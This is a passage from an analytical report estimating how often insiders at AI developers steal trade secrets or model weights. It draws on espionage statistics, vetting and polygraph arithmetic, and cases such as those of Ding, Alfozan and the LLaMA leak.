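Peter Kim, an engineer at the chip designer Broadcom, admitted taking trade secrets before he left, and he consulted them in his new job at a Chinese start-up. He was sentenced to eight months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Another engineer, Gong, received nearly four years for stealing an employer's secrets. Like Ding, he had applied to Chinese talent programs. The Department of Justice quotes an email in which he wrote that he "took a risk" by going to China because he worked for an American military company.

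In August 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. Because a civil complaint gives only one side's account, the rate calculated below treats this case as alleged. The same month, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of the 2-nanometre manufacturing process from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. One had moved to a chipmaking equipment supplier. Also in 2025, a South Korean court sent a former Samsung manager to prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese competitor.

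The closest parallel to the theft of model weights comes from outside the AI industry. Peter Williams, a former executive of the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) links his case to sanctions on buyers and distributors of American cyber tools. Like model weights, a cyber tool is a file that a buyer can use without building a factory. His case also shows that restricting a secret to senior staff doesn't remove the risk.

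| Employer | What was stolen | Standing of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Ding) | AI chip and data center designs | Proven at trial, under appeal |
| Broadcom (Kim) | Chip company trade secrets | Admitted |
| Military supplier (Gong) | Employer's trade secrets | Proven, sentenced |
| L3Harris (Williams) | Trade secrets, linked to cyber tools | Admitted |
| Samsung | Memory-chip technology | Proven at first trial, 2025 |
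| TSMC | 2-nanometre process | Alleged in charges, August 2025 |
| xAI | Confidential files about its AI models | Alleged in a civil suit |

These cases are examples and not a complete list, and like CERT's they probably over-represent thefts for foreign companies.

### Known thefts per AI employee

Calculating a rate requires a population size, but nobody publishes the number of people doing technical AI work at the leading developers. We assume that the leading American developers together employed an average of about 17,000 AI researchers and engineers from 2020 to 2025, or about 100,000 employee-years. The true number could easily be half or twice that. We exclude chipmakers, which have far larger workforces, along with their cases.

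Ding is the only proven case in this group, and the xAI engineer would be a second if the allegation is true. The last row of the table adds five hypothetical civil suits to show how much the rate would rise if a wider search found more cases.

| Known cases, 2020–2025 | 50,000 employee-years | 100,000 employee-years | 200,000 employee-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proven) | 20 per million | 10 per million | 5 per million |
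| 2 (with the xAI allegation) | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 7 (with five more suits) | 140 | 70 | 35 |

These figures reasonably suggest a rate of 10 to 20 cases per million employee-years, but chance alone makes it very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.3 to 56 per million for one case in 100,000 employee-years, and 2 to 72 per million for two cases.

The central estimate is 14 to 29 times the rate of espionage among cleared Americans, and somewhat higher than the 6.7 per million in the five intelligence workforces. This is weak evidence that AI engineers are less trustworthy. Stealing trade secrets is a broader offence than espionage, since it includes taking files to a domestic competitor. This report also considers AI developers partly because of the Ding case, and selecting them for that reason inflates the rate, just as choosing an agency for its scandals would. Even if the true rate were 4 per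 million, the figure obtained above from Nowrasteh's count, the chance of at least one known case in 100,000 employee-years would be 33%.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The public learned of Ding's theft about 21 months after his first upload. If that delay is typical, and delays vary in the same way as the lengths of the spying careers discussed earlier, the public would still not have known about nearly 30% of thefts that began between 2020 and 2025 at the end of 2025. The share would be higher in a workforce that grew quickly, because more of its person-years are recent.

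Companies also keep many cases to themselves. If AI developers dealt internally with 76% of the thefts they discovered, the share of insider incidents handled that way in the 2017 survey, 10 known cases per million would mean about 42 discovered ones. If they also discovered only half of all thefts, the true rate would be about 83 per million. The chance of at least one theft among 1,000 employees over five years would then rise from 5% to 34%. The 76% is probably too high for serious thefts, which companies have more reason to take to court, but the true rate of trade-secret theft could still plausibly be several times the known one.

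### When model weights have leaked

The cases so far concern designs, documents and tools. The starting point for weights is the zero count through December 2025, mentioned earlier, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Meta and Mistral model leaks, also mentioned earlier, are borderline cases.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights for download on a public forum. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, said it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

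Both leaks can reasonably be counted as insider cases, since an insider need not be an employee. Whoever leaked LLaMA seems to have had permission to hold the weights but not to publish them, and the same is true of the customer's employee if Mensch was right. Neither company could get its weights back. A laboratory that shares weights with customers or cloud providers faces the same risk.

But neither leak is much like an employee secretly selling a company's best model. Meta was already sharing LLaMA with outside researchers under a licence, and it let the public download the next version a few months later. Mistral's model was an old one that customers already had. Both leakers released the weights openly, so the leaks became known at once, whereas a spy would try to keep the theft secret.

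Counting the leaks also means adding everyone who received the weights to the denominator. If 2,000 outside researchers had LLaMA for one week before the leak, they would add only 38 person-years, and one leak in that time is a rate of about 26,000 per million person-years. The number of researchers is invented, but the rate would be very high for any plausible number. Giving a file to a large group of people with little to lose is a very different policy from giving it to employees. The leaks are therefore best left out of the count for a laboratory that keeps its weights in-house, but they are the most relevant evidence available for one that sends its weights to outsiders.

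### An upper bound on weight theft

Applying the rule of three to weight theft requires an estimate of the person-years of access. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. If each had an average of 500 access holders, there were 6,000 that year. Suppose that there had been 1,000 in 2021, 1,500 in 2022, 2,500 in 2023 and 4,000 in 2024. The total for the five years is 15,000 person-years, and the upper limit is

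3 ÷ 15,000 = 2 in 10,000, or 200 per million person-years

These headcounts are assumptions, and halving them all would double the limit. The calculation also assumes that every theft would have become public by December 2025. The table shows the effect of changing other assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Upper limit per million person-years |
|---|---|
| No thefts in 15,000 person-years | 200 |
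| One of the leaks counts as a theft | 316 |
| Both leaks count | 420 |
| Leaving out 2025, as too recent for thefts to have surfaced | 333 |
| Leaving out 2024 as well | 600 |
| Only a quarter of thefts ever become public | 800 |

The denominator stays at 15,000 in the rows for the leaks, although a proper count would also include the outsiders who had access. Leaving out recent years makes a large difference because the assumed number of access holders grew quickly. If other thefts took about as long to come to light as the one in the Ding case, many from 2024 and most from 2025 would still have been secret at the end of 2025.

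Even at the lowest limit, 200 per million, a laboratory with 1,000 access holders would have a 63% chance of losing its weights at least once in five years. At 10 per million, the lower estimate for known thefts of trade secrets, there would be an 86% chance of seeing no weight thefts in 15,000 person-years, so an empty record would be likely at that rate too.

The absence of publicly known thefts of model weights is stronger evidence against very high rates. The illustration at the end of the discussion of industry reports arrived at a rate of 450 thefts per million people with access to a company's most valuable asset. At that rate, 15,000 person-years would produce nearly seven weight thefts, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.1%. If only a quarter of thefts became public, the chance of seeing none would be 18%, so a rate of 450 per million would remain possible.

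Secrecy between companies is therefore one of the main obstacles to a better limit. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what AI security most needs. A trusted system for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence ranked second, behind a national policy for deterring theft and sabotage by foreign states. Some of the writers work for companies that sell AI security services, though these companies would not obviously profit from the sharing of incident reports. If the laboratories pooled their confidential records and headcounts, they could replace the assumed 15,000 person-years with an actual figure and include thefts they had discovered but never announced. They would still miss undetected thefts, as Google would have missed Ding's if it had stopped looking after he signed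 his statement.

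## What vetting does to the rate

Nearly all the Americans counted in the espionage rates had passed a background investigation, and most AI researchers haven't. If vetting stops nine in ten future spies, an unvetted workforce with the same access would have ten times the rate of betrayal, but if it stops only one in ten, the rate would be about 11% higher, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

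### What a clearance investigation checks

An applicant for a clearance fills in long government forms and gives fingerprints. According to Gekker and colleagues, investigators then look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. Some agencies add a polygraph, and a false answer can have legal consequences.

An official called an adjudicator evaluates the results. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* explains that a bad record doesn't automatically lead to a denial. The adjudicator weighs nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was and whether it leaves the person open to coercion, and resolves any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

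Few applicants are denied a clearance, though the government publishes no overall denial rate. The last official table to name individual agencies covers fiscal 2015, when the CIA denied 8.5% of applicants and the NSA 6.1%, while the FBI, the State Department and the DIA each denied 0.1% or less. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives rates for ten unnamed agencies, with denials ranging from 0% to 5.9% and revocations of existing clearances from 0% to 2.3%. The Defense Department's main adjudication office recorded 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021, or 0.22%, but those cases included other kinds of decisions.

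Much of this variation comes from labelling, since some agencies drop unsuitable applicants in an earlier hiring review and don't count them as clearance denials. More recent figures are scarce. ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a security clearance* (2021) reports that the government blacked out the denial and revocation figures for fiscal 2019. GAO, Congress's auditor, considers official data on how long clearances take too unreliable for proper oversight.

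Financial problems are the most common reason for denying a clearance. Of 486 denials of contractors in 2017, 378 cited financial problems and 33 cited foreign influence. In 151 of these cases, the applicant had hidden a problem and received a temporary clearance after the initial checks missed it, but the full investigation found it.

It is less clear whether the grounds for denying clearances predict espionage. In 1985 a Pentagon commission under General Richard Stilwell asked for evidence that they were linked to the likelihood of leaking secrets. Fischer's *Espionage*, an article for security staff from the early 1990s, reports some of the resulting research. Of 117 known spies, 39 had abused drugs or alcohol, which Fischer considers disproportionately high compared with other employees. But such abuse was more common among the spies who were intercepted before they passed anything. Screening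 for substance abuse may therefore remove more spies who would have failed anyway than spies who would have succeeded.

### When spies decide to spy

Of Herbig's 209 offenders, 138 held a clearance when they began, and another 12 used documents or memories from access they had lost. Hardly anyone gets access to classified information without a clearance, so most spies would have passed vetting however well it worked, and these counts don't show that vetting fails.

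In a government study called Project Slammer, psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 convicted spies, most of them in maximum security prisons. Fischer reports that none had entered a position of trust intending to spy. By the rule of three, the share of such spies who enter with that intention is unlikely to be above 10%. But the study covered only spies who had been caught and agreed to talk, and a spy may prefer to say he went wrong later.

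The interviews also couldn't include anyone vetting had turned away. The researchers would have heard the same answers even if vetting had stopped every applicant who already meant to spy. Project Slammer is therefore poor evidence of how many spies vetting prevents. It does provide good evidence that most of the remaining risk comes from people who change after they are cleared.

Their ages suggest the same thing. Herbig finds that 51% of those who started spying after 1990 were at least 40. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer with a TS/SCI clearance, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defence. No check at the start of his career could have predicted this. He was required to report foreign contacts, but he changed her name on the form to a man's.

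Marta Velazquez, Ana Montes and Kendall Myers were exceptions. All three had agreed to spy for Cuba before they were cleared for the jobs in which they spied. Cuban officers had told Myers to look for work with classified access. Stricter checks at hiring might have stopped these three, but could have done little about Bishop.

### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate people with a Secret clearance every ten years and those with a Top Secret clearance every five, according to the Defense Department. If someone ran into trouble at a random point in the cycle, the next check would come an average of five years later for a Secret clearance and two and a half years later for a Top Secret one.

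Continuous vetting replaces this schedule with automated searches of records, information from the employing agency, and investigations of any concerns that arise. The Defense Department enrolled all of its roughly 3.6 million clearance holders by October 2021, and Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) reports full enrolment for national security positions across the government. In May 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) ended periodic reinvestigations for cleared contractors, who now update a questionnaire every five years (DCSA, 2026). It stopped offering nearly all such reinvestigations at the end of June.

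Officials have published some striking successes. Military Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) describes an employee wanted for attempted murder. Continuous vetting found his arrest warrant five and a half years before his next reinvestigation was due. Another alert, three days after an employee was enrolled, revealed an investigation into ties with a terrorist organization. These cases show that the system finds existing records quickly, but Bishop's affair would have left no such record.

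The volume of alerts is a problem. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* reports about 1.13 alerts with new information per hundred enrolled people in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, or about 45,000 a year per million people at that pace. At the earlier estimate of 2 new spies a year per million clearance holders, investigators would face more than 20,000 alerts for every new spy, even if every spy triggered one. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows the backlog of alerts needing further investigation rising from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. ExecutiveGov reports complaints that unresolved alerts have kept some employees from changing jobs.

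The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government, rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. None of these publications reports how many spies continuous vetting has caught.

In the earlier example of spies with a 5% yearly chance of being caught and a 15% chance of stopping for another reason, investigators caught a quarter of them. If continuous vetting doubled the chance of being caught to 10%, they would catch 40%, after an average of four years instead of five. The number of people who start spying would fall only if the greater risk deterred some of them.

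### Testing 10,000 people for 10 spies

The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signals while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a worked example in which an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, uses such a test to look for the spies. The test has an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that if one spy and one innocent employee are picked at random, the spy will look more deceptive 90% of the time.

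The agency must choose how suspicious a result has to be before it counts as a failure. A low threshold catches most spies, but a high one is needed to spare most innocent people.

| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
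| Innocent share of those who fail | 99.5% | 95.1% |

With the low threshold, the agency catches 8 of the 10 spies, but 16% of innocent employees also fail, or about 200 for each spy caught. With the high threshold, only 39 innocent employees fail, but 8 spies pass and may seem more trustworthy than before. In both cases, nearly everyone who fails is innocent, because there are 999 innocent employees for every spy.

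The example makes the polygraph look better than it is. The council assumed a more accurate test than the research supports. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the questions are much clearer than "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" Spies can also practise for the test, as Velazquez and Montes did in Cuba.

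The assumed number of spies is also high. If 2 clearance holders per million start spying each year and continue for five years, there are 10 active spies per million, a hundredth of the share in the example. The low threshold would then flag about 20,000 innocent people for each spy. At the intelligence agencies, where the true rate may be ten times as high, it would flag about 2,000 for each spy.

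Doctors deal with this problem by giving a better test to everyone who tests positive on the first one. If the agency had a second, independent test as good as the first, retesting the 1,606 people who failed would leave about 6 spies among 262 suspects. The council found no suitable follow-up test for the polygraph, and recommended using a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further. It accepted that polygraphs may deter spying and prompt confessions because people believe they work. The Department of Energy later cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

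The same arithmetic applies to any warning sign, including debt, foreign travel and unusual downloads. A laboratory that tested 1,000 access holders at the low threshold would flag about 160 innocent people and probably no spies.

### How much vetting lowers the rate

Comparing cleared with uncleared staff can't isolate the effect of vetting because the groups differ in other ways. Cleared staff have secrets that foreign governments want, so they have more opportunity to spy. They also face long prison sentences and closer monitoring, which would deter some of them even if nobody had checked their backgrounds. A fair test would give similar people the same access and vet only some of them, but no government is likely to run one.

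Such a test would also have to be very large because spying is so rare. Researchers would need more than 10 million person-years in each group to distinguish reliably between 2 and 4 betrayals per million person-years, even if every spy were detected.

Agencies with different denial rates offer a crude substitute.

| Agency | Applicants denied, 2015 | Betrayals per million person-years, 1980–2015 |
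|---|---|---|
| CIA | 8.5% | 11 |
| NSA | 6.1% | 2.8 |
| FBI | 0.1% | 6.5 |
| State Department | 0.1% | 8.3 |
| DIA | 0.0% | 8.3 |

The CIA and NSA together had 5.8 betrayals per million person-years, and the other three had 7.5. Chance could explain the gap, since the data are compatible with the stricter agencies' rate being anywhere from a third of the others' to 1.7 times as high. The denial rates also come from a single year and partly reflect labelling, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of vetting.

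The denial rate does limit how much rejecting applicants can achieve. If an agency rejects a fraction *d* of applicants, and they would have been *k* times as likely to betray it as the people it accepts, then

unvetted rate ÷ vetted rate = 1 + d × (k − 1)

Fischer's figures on substance abuse suggest a value for *k*. Of 117 spies, 39 were substance abusers. If a tenth of all employees were too, which is only a guess, abusers were 4.5 times as likely to spy as other employees. If an agency rejected 5% of applicants and all of them carried that level of risk, its rate without vetting would have been only 18% higher. If they were 20 times as risky as the people it hired, the rate would have been about double. For vetting to lower the rate tenfold, they would have to be about 180 times as risky, which is hard to believe when most were rejected because of their debts.

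Vetting also discourages some people from applying. If it deters as many as it rejects, *d* rises to 10%, and with a *k* of 20 the unvetted rate is almost three times the vetted one. So a defensible guess is that screening at hiring lowers the rate by a factor of between 1.2 and 3. Continuous vetting might lower it further, but there are no data on how much.

Applicants sent by a foreign intelligence service could make the factor much larger, because almost all of them would go on to spy. At 2 betrayals per million person-years, 100,000 employees would produce one new spy in five years. Rejecting one planted applicant would prevent as much espionage as those 100,000 employees would commit in that time.

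### Background checks at AI companies

Gekker and colleagues say that most technology companies use commercial background checks, which typically cover only criminal records and past employment. They consider these checks insufficient for AI laboratories because the checks can't reveal money troubles, contacts with foreign intelligence or vulnerability to coercion. They propose government-supported vetting, with stricter levels for people who can access model weights. The experts they consulted ranked this proposal tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not place it in their top ten for importance.

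The claim plausibly describes what commercial checks miss, but no one has measured how many thefts better checks would prevent. Gekker and colleagues give two examples. The first is North Korean operatives who have obtained remote IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images. They intend to deceive the employer from the start, so stronger identity checks should help a great deal. The second is Linwei Ding, who began copying Google's files about three years after it hired him in 2019. Nothing now public suggests that a deeper investigation at hiring would have found a reason to reject him.

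A company can't simply copy the government's methods. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that wrongly failed tests had harmed an estimated 400,000 workers a year before the law, and notes that Congress exempted government agencies. Federal law also restricts questions about an applicant's health and bans discrimination by national origin, so a company that treated foreign relatives as a warning sign could face a lawsuit. (The national figures on foreign-born spies, distorted by arms smuggling, would be a poor defence.)

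Formal clearances are not an easy substitute. A company needs a government sponsor to obtain them, and they are normally open only to US citizens, which would exclude many AI researchers. They are also slow to obtain. Jones reports that the fastest 90% of first Top Secret clearances took an average of 205 days in early fiscal 2026. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and discourage talented applicants.

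They also recommend repeating checks periodically and whenever an employee's access changes significantly. A laboratory could therefore reserve its most thorough check for people about to gain access to the weights. It would investigate far fewer people than if it vetted every recruit, and it would learn about any debts or foreign approaches since they were hired.

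## How far the rates carry over to AI researchers

AI researchers differ from the people in the espionage records in other ways besides vetting. How much those other differences matter depends on the starting rate. The table gives the candidate rates per million person-years, along with figures corrected for undiscovered cases.

| Evidence | Rate per million | What it counts | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
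| PERSEREC database, 1980–2015 | 0.7 known, about 2 corrected | Clearance holders who began spying or a related offence | Many clearance holders see little worth selling |
| Five intelligence workforces, 1980–2015 | 6.7 known, about 20 corrected | Staff and former staff who began to spy or leak | Rough headcounts, and agencies partly chosen for famous cases |
| Soviet and East German archives | No rate, but a correction of about three times | Agents whom nobody caught at the time | Mostly ideological spies in unusual settings |
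| CERT corpus | No usable rate | Insider crimes, mostly from court records | No population to divide by |
| Ponemon Institute | About 400 | Malicious incidents of every kind, per employee | Broad definition, and only organizations with incidents |
| AI developers, 2020–2025 | 10–20 known | Trade secret thefts, per technical employee | One proven case and one alleged |
| AI developers, model weights only | None known, upper limit 200 | Weight thefts, per access holder | Assumed headcounts, and thefts may stay secret |

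The Ponemon Institute's figure is so high mostly because it includes minor misconduct. The closest comparisons for theft of model weights are the intelligence agencies, whose staff hold secrets that foreign states badly want, and the AI developers. But the agencies vet their staff thoroughly, and the AI developers' rate is based on very few cases.

### A recording device at OpenAI

A new case bears on several of the differences. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the company used its own AI models to trace the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined in July 2025. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he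 was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

The defendant is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors later told the court that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They believe that many of them involve trade secrets and that he uploaded some to Dropbox. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he has no covert ties to the Saudi government. In late November, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported his release.

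Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets. They have also left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

If the allegations are true, Alfozan was a malicious insider, but he had no authority to enter the conference room and so did not misuse permission to see a secret. Several of the intellectual property thieves in CERT's foreign cases also lacked permission for what they took. A laboratory that counts only people with authorized access leaves out such insiders.

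The case falls outside the 2020–2025 count. If the leading American developers employed 30,000 technical staff in 2026, which is a guess, extending the count by a year gives one proven and two alleged cases in 130,000 employee-years. That is 23 per million employee-years, with a 95% interval of 5 to 67, or 8 per million counting only the proven case. The extra year barely changes the estimate, which remains too uncertain to show whether thefts are becoming more common.

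### The value of one copy

A set of weights is probably worth more to a thief than almost any single document. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Hanssen's indictment called for him to forfeit $1.4 million for two decades of spying. A foreign state could pay a hundred times that for the weights and still spend less than training the model would cost.

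Industrial spying can return far more than it costs. Nowrasteh cites research by Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who linked Stasi intelligence reports to the productivity of East German industries. They put the return at about €4.6 billion in 1988, compared with annual spending of about €6.4 million. Most of the gain came from a relatively small amount of high-quality information. But the returns eventually fell to almost nothing because East German factories were too primitive to use what the spies sent. Model weights partly avoid this problem because a buyer with enough suitable chips can run them immediately. But they lose value as better models appear, so a buyer may need a new theft every year or so.

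All this should push the rate up, but only the government data give any idea of how much. Americans with Top Secret access betrayed it four to six times as often as those with lower clearances. The table's rates for the five intelligence workforces are about ten times those for all clearance holders, but the ratio falls to a little under five when both groups are counted by the same rules and only people in access are included. Nobody has measured whether the effect keeps growing for even more valuable secrets. Buyers will also offer more for such secrets, but that may not make employees more willing to sell.

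### Interest from foreign states

AI companies expect foreign intelligence services to approach their staff. OpenAI's training sessions include a story about a spy who befriends an employee at a playground while both are there with their children, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings. These warnings don't show how often such approaches happen.

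The Alfozan case provides better evidence. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors described WhatsApp messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project. Offering someone a job is different from asking him to spy, and the public allegations don't establish that anyone asked him to plant a recorder. But Saudi Arabia had recruited inside a technology company before. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of passing on information about the kingdom's critics, and prosecutors accused a second employee, who left the country before they could charge him.

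China probably makes many more attempts. Nowrasteh suggests that its government encourages large numbers of amateurs, most of whom fail. This would mean more approaches, each less likely to succeed, so a laboratory can't infer its risk from the number of approaches alone.

Foreign interest certainly raises the rate for AI researchers above that of the average clearance holder, but it may not raise it above the rate at the CIA or FBI, which foreign services have targeted for decades. Its effect also can't be separated from the effect of the secrets' value, because the two agencies have both valuable secrets and foreign interest in them. Adjusting the government-wide rate once for value and again for foreign interest would count the same effect twice.

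Randy Watt, who runs a security assessment firm, told The Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Mint) that one arrest means "there are half a dozen out there". If that means six undiscovered spies for each one caught, the detection fraction is 14%. This is within the range that the Soviet and German archives suggest, but Watt gave no evidence for his estimate and has a commercial interest in a high number of undiscovered spies.

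### Pay and changes of employer

High pay ought to reduce the rate, because well-paid people are less likely to have the money troubles that lead to most clearance denials, and a buyer must offer more to tempt them. Alfozan had a base salary of $385,000 plus substantial equity, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026). In one of CERT's cases, a foreign organization paid a senior research engineer more than $150,000 for over five years of trade secrets. Someone on Alfozan's base salary would earn $150,000 in under five months.

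Unvested stock gives an employee another reason to behave, since he can lose a fortune if he is fired. Alfozan allegedly told his Saudi contact that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. If the charge is true, the stock kept him at the company but did not stop him from bugging it. The restraint weakens once the stock has vested, and a public offering could remove it for many employees at about the same time.

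A foreign employer may offer status instead of a higher salary. The start-up that approached Linwei Ding at Google offered to make him chief technology officer at about $178,000 a year, less than half of Alfozan's base pay. Nobody has compared theft rates among well-paid and badly paid engineers with the same access, so the size of any effect of pay is unknown.

Frequent job changes raise the rate. The earlier calculation from CERT's evidence suggested that a company with four times the staff turnover would have 1.75 to 2.5 times as many thefts. AI researchers change jobs often, and Mint reports that Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files. The rate for AI developers already includes this effect, so the adjustment applies only to rates from workforces with lower turnover.

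Demand from competitors probably matters less for weights than for designs. A leading American laboratory has its own models and would face ruinous legal trouble if it were caught running a rival's. An engineer who remembers how a competitor solved a problem is much more useful to it than stolen weights, and much harder to detect. A start-up outside the reach of American courts has more reason to want the weights.

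### Relatives abroad

A foreign government can threaten an employee's family or offer to help them. Clearances are normally open only to citizens, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. RAND includes extortion among the methods a foreign service could use to get access to model weights. This difference therefore raises the expected rate of malicious insiders among AI researchers relative to cleared personnel.

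There is little evidence that such pressure has worked on AI researchers. After Alfozan's arrest, his wife and baby flew out of the United States on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for, according to prosecutors. That suggests a connection with officials, but it isn't evidence of a threat. In most of the foreign cases that CERT examined, the thief's country of birth benefited. National pride, business contacts or family visits could explain that just as well as coercion.

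Nowrasteh's national rates, which are about six times as high for foreign-born people as for native-born Americans, give a rough limit on the effect of foreign ties. Arms smuggling distorts this ratio, so it is a poor guide to colleagues in a laboratory. If the ratio did apply, and half of a laboratory's staff were foreign-born, the laboratory's average rate would be 3.5 times that of an entirely native-born workforce (the average of one and six). Even this generous allowance for foreign ties changes the rate by less than a factor of ten.

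### Conviction

Some AI researchers believe powerful models should be open to everyone, and others believe the technology could cause a catastrophe. Either belief could lead someone to leak confidential information, but each puts different information at risk.

A person who thinks a model is dangerous has little reason to release its weights, because more people could then misuse it. He is more likely to disclose a document or warn someone in authority. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters article, describes staff who raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Five people also described the company's practices to reporters.

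Alarm about AI may nevertheless lead to breaches of confidentiality. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information. Three cases among the 30,000 technical staff assumed for 2026 would be a rate of 100 per million, with an interval of 21 to 292. That is several times the known rate of trade secret theft. But mishandling can be careless rather than malicious, the three cases may stem from a single episode, and choosing a year because it had a prominent incident inflates the rate.

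The belief that models should be openly released is the more direct threat to weights. Whoever leaked Meta's LLaMA weights may have held it, but their motives are unknown. An employee with this belief can also act on it lawfully by joining a company that publishes its models, an option Snowden did not have with the NSA's secrets.

The worst precedent is the 1940s, when a shared ideology led many Americans to spy for the Soviet Union, including the physicist Theodore Hall at Los Alamos. Applying the Venona multiplier for government insiders to the known agency rate of 6.7 per million gives about 130 per million. AI researchers today show no sign of a comparable loyalty to a foreign state, so this figure is useful only as a stress test.

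### Penalties and monitoring

Stealing from a company carries a lighter punishment than spying on the government. Ames and Hanssen received life sentences. Ding received a day less than a year, Abouammo got 42 months, and Alfozan faces at most five years on the present charge. If the chance of being caught is one in four, a one-year sentence works out to an average of three months in prison, and a 30-year sentence to seven and a half years.

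The gap in prison sentences should raise the rate of theft among AI researchers, but nobody knows by how much. People who expect never to be caught may give little thought to sentences, and a researcher who is caught also loses a well-paid career.

Monitoring is harder to compare. Staff at an intelligence agency usually read secrets in guarded rooms, without personal phones. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Such tools make amateurs more capable, although they can also log their queries.

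OpenAI replies that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository does not contain the weights. It has also begun to spend more on security, and in August the executive in charge of that effort reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to it, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. Unauthorized copying is also easier to notice with weights than with documents, because frontier models are terabytes in size, according to RAND.

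Weak monitoring therefore probably raises the rate for designs and documents, but it could raise or lower the rate for weights. OpenAI found the recorder within weeks, while Google took 19 months to find Ding's main theft, but the two cases are hard to compare because somebody can stumble on a physical device more easily than on a copied file.

### Two routes to a rate

The differences overlap so much that multiplying a separate adjustment for each would count some effects more than once. It is safer to start from the two closest groups and correct only for what is clearly missing.

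The known rate of spying at the intelligence agencies is 6.7 per million, which becomes 11 to 47 after allowing for undiscovered spies. Staff screening may have lowered the rate by a factor of 1.2 to 3. Removing that effect gives 14 to 140 per million for an unvetted workforce with equally tempting secrets. Among AI researchers, high pay could lower this figure, while light penalties, job changes and foreign ties could raise it. There are no reliable estimates of the size of these effects.

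The known rate of trade secret theft among AI developers is 10 to 20 per million. Allowing for cases that companies never discovered or never announced could raise it to about 80.

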